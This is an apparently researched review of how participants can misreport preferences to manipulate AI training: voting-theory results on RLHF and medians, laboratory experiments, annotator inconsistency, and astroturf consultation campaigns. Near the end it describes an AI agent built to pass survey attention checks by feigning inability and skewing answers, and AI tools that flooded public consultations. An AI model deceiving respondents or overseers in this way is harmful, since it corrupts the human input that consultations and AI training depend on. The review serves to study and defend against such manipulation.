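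Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method in some cases achieves no more than about 1/k of the best possible total welfare, however much data it has. The proof treats the learning problem as an election in which each option has its own feature, so labellers can rank the options in any order. Each labeller values their favourite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost nothing.

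The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must either follow one labeller or choose between two fixed options. If it follows one of k labellers, that person's favourite may be everybody else's last choice, while their second choice is everybody else's favourite. The method then picks an option worth 1 in total over one worth almost k. If it can only choose between two fixed options, its choice is worth almost nothing when everybody wants a third.

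Lotteries do no better in the worst case. Suppose k labellers each have a different favourite, but all share a second choice that they like almost as much. A random dictatorship, which picks the favourite of a randomly chosen labeller, produces a total welfare of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce almost k. Mixing in rules that choose between two fixed options hardly helps, because when there are many options such rules seldom pick the shared second choice. These lotteries can therefore guarantee at most 20% of the best possible welfare with five labellers, and at most 1% with 100. These cases are extreme, and the theorem doesn't establish how often similar ones occur.

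### The pessimistic median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a rule that is only approximately strategyproof. Their method has five steps:

1. For each labeller separately, find the weights that make their answers most probable.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the region of weights that the answers do not rule out. The region shrinks as the labeller answers more questions.
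3. Take one set of weights from each labeller's region and compute the coordinate-wise median. Do this for every possible selection, which gives a set of candidate medians.
4. Score each policy by its worst result under any of these candidates. This is the pessimistic part, and it stops the system from favouring a policy only because the data say little about it.
5. Deploy the policy with the best score.

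A labeller's gain from lying is at most on the order of κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ measures how well a labeller's questions cover everything the model might do. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeller halves this bound. The coverage has to be broad because a liar could steer the system towards a policy far from the best one, and the data must be informative about that policy too.

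Ignoring the coverage factor, the welfare loss is at most of the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n). The first term reflects the difference between a median and an average, and it shrinks with more labellers. The second comes from errors in estimating each person's weights, and it grows with the number of labellers. If that number doubles, each labeller must give four times as many answers to keep the second term the same size.

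Current datasets fall far short of this. Community Alignment, a public collection of preferences between chatbot replies, has 2,387 annotators who gave at least 20 answers, about 57 each. If 15 features describe the replies, the first term is 0.08 and the second is above 1,200, before any constants. A bound this large guarantees nothing, though the method might still perform better than its bound.

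The guarantees also depend on what the model can do. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the achievable mixes of features fill a *hyperrectangle*, a box with one side for each feature, so developers can raise or lower any feature within its range without affecting the others. The best policy then maximizes every feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes every feature whose median weight is negative. Because only the signs of the medians matter, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether each feature is good or bad, and exaggeration has no effect.

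The two-labeller example doesn't fit this assumption, because no option offers ¾ of the first feature together with ½ of the second. When features trade off like this, one person can manipulate a coordinate-wise median of the weights. Suppose three labellers' weights are (5, 2), (3, 3) and (10, 6). The median is (5, 3), so A beats B by 4 to 3.75. The first labeller prefers B, and can report (10, 2) to raise the median to (10, 3), which makes B win by 7.5 to 6.5. Chatbot replies often involve such trade-offs, since a more complete answer is usually longer.

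### Voting question by question

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, but they treat the model's behaviour over many separate choices between two options as the outcome. For each choice, they subtract the second option's features from the first's and multiply the result by the model's chance of picking the first option minus one half. The average over all the choices the model will face is its *impact vector*. A person's benefit, compared with a model that picks either option with equal probability, is the sum of the vector's entries, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature.

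Suppose the model faces only the choice between A and B from the two-labeller example, where the feature difference is (−¼, ½). A model that picks A 90% of the time has the impact vector 0.4 × (−¼, ½) = (−0.1, 0.2). Labeller 1 is 0.1 worse off than if the model chose by coin flip, and labeller 2 is 0.2 better off. Two models with the same impact vector are equally good for everyone, however complicated they are inside.

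The vector also makes it easy to see which rules are strategyproof. Suppose the system uses each person's reported weights only to work out which side they would take on each question, then settles each question by a rule under which an extra vote for an option never hurts that option. Exaggerating the weights changes nothing, because only the side counts, and a false vote can only push a question away from the answer the person prefers. Majority voting on each question qualifies, and so does answering each question in proportion to the votes, which on average has the same effect as a random dictatorship. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because the model never has to choose among three options at once.

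Running a random dictatorship literally would mean training a model for every participant and picking one at random for each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have the same impact vector, meaning the same overall effect on each person's welfare, because any blend of achievable impacts is also achievable. At the edge of the achievable set, a single model can only approximate that vector, though as closely as the developers like. The single model does not have to match the split of opinion on every question.

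Like the median, a random dictatorship gives no weight to how much people care. Suppose one person values option A 10 points more than option B, while nine others each value B 1 point more than A. A is better by 1 point in total, but a random dictatorship picks B nine times out of ten, which is worse than flipping a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any random dictatorship, some set of preferences reduces welfare to an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible, unless the designers care about only one person's welfare.

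Real disagreements are milder. Researchers estimated each participant's weights from four sets of human choices and compared an equal-chance random dictatorship with the model that maximises total welfare.

| Choices | Welfare lost | Average gap between majority and minority | Unseen answers that the fitted weights predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
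| Which chatbot reply is better (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Who gets donated food (412 Food Rescue) | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Whom a self-driving car spares (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly divided. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree about which way each feature should count and differ over how much, which limits the loss. The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable, because its weights predict only 60% of a person's answers and so contain a lot of noise, which may account for some of the measured disagreement. The food data come from just 19 people.

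Even so, a loss of between a sixth and two-fifths is a substantial sacrifice for honesty. In return, when people choose decisively, the random dictatorship spreads benefits more evenly than either the welfare-maximising model or ordinary RLHF in all four datasets. It still leaves some Community Alignment annotators worse off than coin flips would.

### Why the results on RLHF seem to clash

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof when annotators answer consistently, because the model then acts like a random dictatorship. Preference learning is open to manipulation according to the Borda result and the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues. These results are compatible because they concern different procedures.

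| | Borda result | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system combines answers | Fits one reward model to everybody's answers | Estimates each labeller's weights and adds them up | Fits one model to everybody's answers |
| What it does with the result | Gives the reply with the highest reward | Adopts the policy with the highest total | Picks between two options with the fitted probabilities |
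| What a liar can change | Answers about a rival reply | The sign and size of any weight | The side taken on each question |
| Can one person gain? | Yes | Yes | Not if everybody always answers consistently |

In the two-labeller example under pooled RLHF with consistent answers, labeller 1 always chooses B over A and labeller 2 always chooses A over B, so the model picks each option half the time. If labeller 1 pretends to have the weights (1, −1), they still choose B, so the result doesn't change. The total benefit is 0.875, which is less than the 1 from summing honest weights but more than the 0.75 from summing weights when labeller 1 lies. Which approach does better therefore depends on how many people would lie.

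The fragile assumption is that annotators answer consistently, since those who waver can gain by acting more certain than they are. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no degree of exaggeration is best, because exaggerating a little more always helps. But as everyone's answers approach complete certainty, the result approaches the random dictatorship again, where annotators have nothing left to gain by misreporting.

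The remaining gap is small when people have clear views. If an annotator picks their preferred option 95% of the time even on the question they are most torn about, the gap is at most about 5% of the typical difference between two options. Real people waver at least a little. In the kidney data, participants contradicted themselves on 6.9% of the questions they saw twice.

The result also depends on the designers fixing each person's share of influence in advance. A paid panel with equal quotas can meet this condition, but a feedback button that anyone may press as often as they like does not, because people who care more can rate more.

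### Paying for honest answers

Economists also make honest reporting worthwhile by charging people for the effect of their reports on others, and several proposals for language models extend this idea. In the two-labeller example, each labeller would pay for the loss their participation causes the other. The system would pick A without labeller 1 and still picks A if labeller 1 answers honestly, so an honest labeller 1 pays nothing and gets ½. If labeller 1 lies and brings about B, labeller 2 loses ½, which labeller 1 has to pay. Lying then leaves labeller 1 with ¾ − ½ = ¼, less than the ½ from answering honestly.

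These payment schemes are hard to use in practice. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, survey them and note that most assume a single round of feedback. Labellers who give feedback repeatedly have more ways to profit from lying, and settling a payment with every user for every question is expensive. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments impractical in many applications. Charging people to influence an AI's values would also favour those who can afford it.

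Designers can also train a neural network to set the payments, penalizing it for any gain that a simulated participant can get by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reviews this approach in auctions, where the simulated bidder may miss the most profitable lie. A payment rule that seemed to resist lying during training can then reward a bidder who finds a better lie.

Hao and Duan avoid payments by changing how much each person's answers count. Their platform asks drivers, for example, whether a road is congested, and later compares the answers with records from road sensors. Drivers who were right gain weight in later rounds. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is then each driver's best strategy, and that the system's total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Under a median it doesn't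 shrink, because a median never shifts weight to the most accurate person. The method works for traffic because the answers can eventually be checked, but no sensor can check a judgment about whom a car ought to spare.

### Groups and invented people

A strategyproof rule protects against one person misreporting at a time, and only while the list of participants stays the same. Moulin's median on a line also withstands groups that misreport together, which is unusual among the rules described here. Two people can trade votes under both question-by-question voting and the coordinate-wise median, each conceding a question that matters little to them.

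Collusion does not always harm other labellers. In the worst case for the random dictatorship, every labeller has a different favourite and all share a second choice. If they agree to report that second choice as their favourite, total welfare rises from about 1 to almost k. They need an agreement because each labeller would do better by reporting their true favourite.

Invented participants are harder to deal with, because a rule that treats all reports alike must count theirs too. Under a random dictatorship, the forty judges who want p = 0.8 begin with a 40% chance of getting their way. Each invented ally adds about half a percentage point, and 21 of them raise the chance to 50.4%. Under the median, the first 19 have no effect, and the 21st moves the result to 0.8. A campaign that can't tell how many allies it needs might find the random dictatorship easier to manipulate, since even a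 few fakes improve its chances.

Strategyproof rules may make invented participants harder to spot. Under an average, a campaign does best with extreme reports such as p = 19, which stand out. Under a median or a random dictatorship, its fake participants can report what its real members believe, so their answers look like those of sincere participants. Developers therefore have to check who is answering, because searching for lies about values won't find these fakes.

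## Tests of whether people and programs misreport when it pays

The theorems show when misreporting is advantageous, but not whether anyone will notice the opportunity or take it. Researchers have tested this with people, in bargaining games and laboratory votes, and with programs built to search for advantageous misreports.

### People who think they are training an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders often reject offers below about 30% of the total. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the game to test whether people choose differently when an AI is learning from them.

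In their first experiment, 110 participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, while another 103 heard nothing about training. Everyone played 24 rounds as the responder, accepting or rejecting offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The training group rejected more of the offers of $1 to $3, which the researchers classed as unfair, but the two groups treated larger offers alike. The published test statistics imply a gap in acceptance rates of about 0.36 standard deviations, which is modest compared with ordinary differences between people.

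Participants may have rejected low offers to teach the AI to offer them more in the follow-up session, where they would face it again and bonuses were three times as large. So in a second experiment, with 339 recruits, Treiman and colleagues added a group who knew that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves. The gap from the control group was 0.69 standard deviations for those training an AI for others and 0.62 for those training one for themselves, a difference well within chance. Both training groups also rejected more offers of $4 than the control group did, so training seems to have raised the amount that people were willing to call fair.

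This generosity cost participants very little. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round came up, or about half a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are high, and that some participants may have been hoping that others would return the favour. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from a feeling of being watched. Only the training groups saw a webcam icon on the screen, as a reminder that the AI was learning from them, and people may behave more virtuously when reminded of an observer.

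Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the same shift across five experiments, whether or not participants stood to benefit from the training. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a summary from the researchers' university, WashU, puts each experiment at roughly 200 to 300 people. When participants played again, knowing that this time nobody would use their choices for training, those who had trained an AI earlier kept rejecting unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. If developers survey people repeatedly, taking part in one round may change how someone answers in the next, even after the reason for changing has gone.

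It is less clear that these people were being strategic. Kool told WashU that they may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, changed the game to separate the two explanations. This time, participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they, or others like them, would later make. A calculating participant training an AI for their own use should have accepted low offers, because doing so pays now and teaches the AI to accept low offers later. Across three experiments, participants rejected low offers instead, which suggests they acted on intuition rather than calculation.

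All these people changed their answers towards fairness, and it is debatable whether that counts as misreporting. Someone who normally accepts $3 has not declared that $3 is fair, so their choices for an AI may express their idea of fairness better than their ordinary choices. But a developer who wanted to learn how people bargain would get a biased answer. A developer fitting a power mean would have to treat the extra refusals as mistakes, all in the same direction, because every power mean scores a split of 7 and 3 above one of 0 and 0.

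### Laboratory votes on averages and medians

Economists who study voting can recognise every misreport because they assign each participant an ideal outcome, and the participant earns more the closer the group's decision comes to it. Researchers can't do this in the ultimatum game, where nobody knows what a participant truly considers fair. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, assigned preferences to groups choosing how much of a public good to provide, with the average of the votes deciding the quantity. The results fell between what honest voting and fully strategic voting would have produced.

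Later experiments found more strategic voting. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, had 135 students vote in groups of five on a whole number from 1 to 100, for up to 80 rounds. Some groups used the average, some the median, and the rest a trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest votes and averages the other three.

Louis and colleagues prove that trimming the extreme votes before averaging does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five people's ideal points on a scale from 0 to 1 are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. Under the plain average, the three lowest vote 0 and the two highest vote 1, giving 0.4. Under the trimmed average they vote the same way, and dropping one 0 and one 1 leaves 0, 0 and 1, giving 0.33. Of the three rules, only the median gives the middle person a reason to vote honestly, and its result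 is that person's ideal, 0.25.

The students came close to these predictions. The table shows the average distance between the group's decision and each of three reference points on the 100-point scale.

| Rule | Distance from the strategic prediction | Distance from the honest prediction | Distance from the middle person's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.6 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Trimmed average | 6.3 | 9.4 | 13.3 |
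| Median | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Under both kinds of average, most votes were at one end of the scale. When Louis and colleagues fitted a mixture of strategic and honest voting to the decisions, strategic voting got a weight of 77% and honest voting 23%. But the conditions made strategic voting easy, because participants knew everyone's ideal point, watched the votes change on screen and could revise their own for at least 20 seconds.

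Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, gave their participants less help. The 120 participants voted in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. In some rounds, they knew only their own ideal division when they voted and learned the group's result afterwards. When the result was the average of the votes, 21% of votes were honest in the first such round and 2% in the fifth.

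They could learn this quickly because each person could work out the total of the others' votes from the average. Suppose someone wants a project to get 50 units, votes for 20, and sees that the average of the five votes is 40. The other four votes must add up to 180. If those votes stay the same, a vote of 70 raises the average to 50. In rounds where participants had an earlier result to react to, 47% of votes were the best possible reply to it. A developer who publishes an averaged criterion and then repeats the survey gives participants the same kind of information, although each person in a large sample can move the average much less.

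Other groups used a median. The medians for three projects rarely add up to 100, so Puppe and Rollmann scaled them all by the same factor until they did. Under this rule, 19% of votes were honest, compared with 6% under the average, and participants earned about 18% more per round. But 19% is surprisingly low, since honest voting was part of the predicted equilibrium for 18 of the 20 roles that participants played.

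Many people voted dishonestly because most could not affect the median, so honesty and dishonesty paid the same. About 60% of the votes were best replies to honest voting by everyone else, and many of those were dishonest. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had "tried to irritate the others". When people knew everyone's preferences, those whose vote could decide the result were honest 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest. A rule that removes the reward for lying can therefore protect the group's decision without making each answer true. This matters if developers also use the individual answers, for example to find out which groups disagree.

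The scaling step also created a loophole. In one setting the participants' ideal divisions were:

| Participant | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |

If everyone votes honestly, the medians are 10, 10 and 60. They add up to 80, so scaling turns them into 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If participant 1 instead votes for 35, 35 and 30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, and scaling doubles them to 20, 20 and 60, exactly what participant 1 wants. Nobody who played this role found the strategy of voting for less than they wanted on the third project and letting the scaling make up the difference.

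In the laboratory, people exaggerated readily when exaggerating was simple and each vote counted for a fifth of the result. Participants in both experiments, mostly students, knew the voting rule and were paid according to the outcome. Paid annotators who compare chatbot replies usually don't know how their judgments are combined, and their pay usually doesn't depend on the result.

### Programs as strategic voters

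Defenders of a manipulable rule can argue that its loopholes are too hard to compute or require too much knowledge about other voters. The students' failure with the scaled median supports this argument for people, but it doesn't hold for programs. There are only 5,151 ways to divide 100 units among three projects in whole numbers, so a program could try them all in an instant. It wouldn't need to check every one, because each unit that participant 1 takes off the third project brings the result closer to their ideal, until the two match at 30.

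The part of the argument about knowledge is harder to dismiss. Holliday and colleagues simulated elections in which neural networks voted without seeing the other ballots. They measured success as *profitability*, the voter's expected gain from the network's ballot compared with an honest one, divided by the difference in value between that voter's favourite and least favourite candidates. Profitability can be negative, because a dishonest ballot can leave the voter worse off than an honest one.

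The networks learned to profit from misreporting under all eight voting methods even when they knew only which candidate in each pair a majority preferred, and not the size of the majority. This held for two of the three ways the researchers generated voters' preferences. Any public collection of pairwise choices between chatbot replies contains at least this much information. By contrast, knowing how many first-place votes each candidate had was of little use with six candidates, except under plurality voting, where those votes decide the winner.

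A proof that a voting rule is hard to manipulate did not always protect it. Nanson's method repeatedly removes candidates whose Borda scores are below average. Working out whether a voter can manipulate it to elect a given candidate is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow without limit, yet the networks learned to manipulate it profitably with up to six candidates. In the third set of simulations, however, voters and candidates had positions in a two-dimensional space and voters preferred nearby candidates. Even the best networks could not profit there under Nanson's method or under Minimax, which chooses the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. The networks also captured a smaller share of the possible gain as the number of candidates rose from three to six. The knowledge barrier therefore protects some rules with some populations, but a designer can't count on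 it without testing the specific rule.

Large language models could make this kind of strategy available to anyone who can describe an election. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a benchmark to measure whether the models can find false ballots that get them a better result than honest ones. Each of its 600 elections has five voters and three to five candidates. The model receives its own true ranking, the other four ballots and the voting rule. Some versions of the prompt ask for an honest ballot, and others ask for the best result the model can get.

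A separate program checks every possible ballot, at most 120 rankings with five candidates, to determine with certainty whether a lie would help and which lie is best. In half of the elections no lie would help, which makes it possible to count how often a model lies with nothing to gain as well as how often it misses a chance to gain by lying. The researchers published the design and reference scores without testing any language models, so the work doesn't yet show how often such models lie.

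In the reference scores, a ballot picked at random improves the result 22% of the time when a profitable lie exists. The rate is 30% under Instant Runoff but only 13% under Borda, which the neural networks exploited easily. Borda is vulnerable because the right lie is easy to work out from a little information, not because most lies work.

The benchmark is also designed to give the model the other voters' ballots, so it tests whether a model can calculate a manipulation, but not whether it could do so with those ballots hidden. For elections this small, a language model that can write and run code can do the calculation by making the same exhaustive check.

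### Regret as a measure of manipulability

When the aggregation rule is itself a trained neural network, there is often no short formula to prove theorems about. Designers therefore estimate how much a participant could gain by misreporting. This quantity is called *regret*. For one participant and one set of reports from everybody else, it is

regret = max over r of [benefit if the participant reports r] − [benefit if the participant reports honestly]

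Both terms measure benefit by the participant's true preferences. In the budget experiment, participant 1 gets about 32 points by voting honestly and 200 by telling the best lie, so the regret is about 168 points. A rule is strategyproof if and only if regret is zero for every participant and every possible set of preferences.

Measuring it usually takes four steps:

1. Generate an artificial population with known preferences.
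2. Choose one participant and keep everybody else's reports fixed.
3. Search for the report that benefits this participant most, typically by starting from the honest one and repeatedly changing it a little in whichever direction helps.
4. Repeat for many participants and populations, and average the gains.

Designers can use this average as the training penalty for a learned rule, as they do for auction payments.

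A low figure is encouraging but not proof, because the search gives only a lower limit on the true regret. If the search had consisted only of the students' own attempts, the budget rule would have scored zero. An automatic search can fail in the opposite case, where small changes achieve nothing. Among the 100 judges who set p by a plain average, one of the forty had to report about 19 to change the system's choice. A search that moved away from the honest 0.8 in small steps would find no benefit, and one that stopped at 10 would record zero regret.

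Averages can also hide rare opportunities to profit from lying. For a related reason, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues chose equal numbers of elections with and without a profitable lie. Under some rules, a random sample might have included so few chances to manipulate that most of the tests would have revealed nothing about manipulation. Real participants may also differ from the artificial population and have preferences for which the network never learned to behave well.

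Regret can be computed exactly when the list of possible reports is short, as in the benchmark. But if each of the 23 weights in the Moral Machine model could take only ten values, each person would have 10²³ possible reports. People can still manipulate a rule with exactly zero regret, such as taking the median of reports of a single number, by adding fake participants.

### Telling strategy from unstable opinion

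Tests that use regret or laboratory votes require someone to know the participants' true preferences. Nobody knows the true preferences of the people who rate chatbot replies, and some raters may not have any. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether annotators contradicted themselves in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar items and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

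One annotator scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had scored identical material inconsistently. They judged that in 57% the annotator had no real opinion, and that in 32% the annotator had made one up on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent cases they found, not to annotations in general.

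Unstable answers in PluriHarms skewed the harm ratings downward, whereas random noise would mostly have cancelled out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators raised the average harm rating and, for 18.6% of prompts, reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Annotators' backgrounds, politics and personalities did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people.

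The result shows that verdicts depend heavily on whose answers developers keep, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model trained on the data. They also have no category for deliberate misreporting, and a filter for consistency could make that problem worse. Suppose five people judge a prompt. Two want a stricter model and call everything of this kind harmful. The other three honestly think the prompt is harmless, so the majority verdict is harmless, but two of the three have wavered on similar prompts. If developers remove those two and keep the two who want a stricter model, because their answers are perfectly consistent, the verdict becomes harmful by two votes to one.

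The opposite mistake is just as easy, because strategy and indecision can look similar in the data. Someone who changes their answer between rounds may be adjusting a strategy, as the budget voters did after seeing each result, or may never have had a firm view.

A better test is to vary the stakes. Developers could tell a random half of the annotators that their answers will train a model and tell the others that they won't, as in the ultimatum experiments. Unstable opinion should affect both halves about equally, so a difference in the average answer would be evidence that people were responding to the consequences. The annotators would need to be new to the work, because Treiman and colleagues' finding about habit suggests that people who have trained an AI before may bring their changed behaviour into the half with nothing at stake. Even then, the test would show a shift in the group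 but not which individuals caused it, and it would miss anyone who doesn't believe what they have been told.

Annotators' working conditions may be another source of error, apart from strategy and lack of opinion. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material could change which replies annotators prefer. If the pressure lasts, the labels could drift in one direction. They propose an audit to look for the effect but have not yet measured it. If it exists, annotators who work under the same difficult conditions could shift a model's criterion together without any agreement, and their labels would look much like those of a coordinated campaign.

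## Records of coordinated campaigns in consultations, surveys and rating systems

Nobody has publicly documented a coordinated campaign to shift an AI's values through a public-input exercise such as Anthropic's vote on principles or OpenAI's 2025 survey. This is only weak evidence that such exercises are safe from manipulation. Companies have run few of them, and the results were only advisory, so organizers of a campaign had little to gain. The companies also hold the data that would reveal a campaign.

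The records of coordinated campaigns come from related fields, where people have flooded government consultations and social media with matching messages. Each case's relevance to AI depends mainly on whether anyone could take part and whether officials counted the responses or weighed their arguments.

### Comments to governments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*.

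Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced over 8.5 million of the fake comments sent to the FCC, or about 49 cents each. Its contractors were supposed to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), they instead made up comments in the names of real people without their consent. One contractor copied names from a stolen database. Three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud.

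There were also fake comments in favour of net neutrality. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million of them, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million. Fake comments for keeping the rules therefore outnumbered those against by about 9.3 million to 8.5 million, but the FCC still repealed the rules. The industry's internal documents suggest that its campaign was meant to give the chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, rather than to persuade the FCC.

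This case is a loose analogy for AI training. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments. The law focuses on the substance of each distinct argument, whereas a reward model learns only from the counts.

Comment counts can still affect how the public sees a proposal. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the US government's website for comments, could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that figure to its public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test that raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a federal grants proposal that had received about 164,000.

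A 2023 UK consultation on smoking and vaping is a closer match, because officials counted the answers to its tick-box questions. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses, of which officials attributed 90,835, or 76%, to bots. Almost all the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), Maani and Gilmore found that removing the bots changed the result from 81.3% of respondents opposing the restrictions to 79.6% supporting them.

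The campaign did not change the outcome. Officials spotted it before they analysed the answers, and the government went ahead with a ban. But the campaign was crude. All but two of the bots answered only three questions, none wrote any text, and many sent identical answers in quick succession from a few internet addresses. If officials had missed them, even the median would have been the bots' answer, and a random dictatorship would have chosen a bot's answer about three times in four.

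Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) adds that Maani and Gilmore couldn't identify the sender, and couldn't check the officials' classification because the health department withheld the technical data. The study does not establish what technology produced the bots. Newspapers described them as AI, but software can fill in tick-boxes without it.

Removing the bots didn't make the sample representative, because the remaining respondents had chosen to take part. People aged 13 to 17 made up 1% of the individuals who replied but 5.8% of the population, and the South West has 10% of England's people but supplied 16% of the replies from England.

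AI may have played a larger part in California in 2025. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, was considering rules that would impose fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, and in June the board rejected the rules 7 to 5. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, carried by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, confirmed the number of comments from public records. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who paid for it.

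It is unclear what the AI did. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region, which could have produced 20,000 genuine supporters. The district's security staff wrote to a small number of the supposed senders. Of the five who answered, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were typical, their answers are consistent with a forgery rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

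Agency insiders thought the messages almost certainly influenced the vote, since agenda items usually attract fewer than about five comments. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. One changed vote would have produced a tie and two would have passed the rules, so the campaign could have mattered, but nobody can isolate its effect. The Sierra Club, which supported the rules, reported a request for an official inquiry in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

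This case resembles the stage at which company staff read public feedback and decide which principles to adopt. Staff can disregard how many messages they receive, but they may still take a large number as a sign of what the public wants.

In 2026 the European Commission received 88,000 responses to a consultation on tobacco rules, while similar consultations usually attract fewer than 1,000. Two Dutch news organisations, Pointer and NOS, analysed more than 65,000 of them and concluded that AI had written 22,500. They traced almost all of these to a tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris International, according to *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) by the National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group.

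Philip Morris advertised its AI tool for responding to the EU tobacco consultation in tobacco shops and by email, and mentioned its own name only in small print. Users answered a few questions, and the tool wrote a response in the first person. One of the eleven concerns users could select favoured stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool added an argument against regulation that the user had not selected. Philip Morris denies rigging the consultation (Eunews, *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation*). The Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded the company for breaking the country's ban on tobacco advertising, but DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* puts the number of fake responses only in the hundreds. The investigation was published while the Commission was still revising the rules, so it couldn't measure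 any effect on them.

The people who used this tool were real, and many may have agreed with what it wrote, so checking that each respondent existed would have stopped very few of the responses. Participants could also submit company-drafted text to an exercise like Anthropic's, which let them add their own statements.

### Machines that answer surveys

To measure opinion, AI developers usually recruit a panel, often online, rather than hold an open consultation. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could pass as a member of such a panel. The agent took on a person's background, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to that person's education level.

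The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. It also got past questions that are easy for a machine and hard for a person by pretending it couldn't answer them. When instructed to, it skewed its answers towards a particular result. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, costing about five cents each, would have been enough to reverse the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

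Those polls were close, so small numbers could tip them. The same is true of any closely divided question in an AI survey.

Westwood built the agent to test surveys and did not uncover a campaign, so the work doesn't show how many existing survey answers come from machines. The agent is a closer analogy than the consultations because it attacks the kind of recruitment that public-input exercises depend on. It would also have avoided the mistakes that exposed the UK bots, since it fills in the whole questionnaire and varies its answers.

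### Rankings and ratings of chatbots

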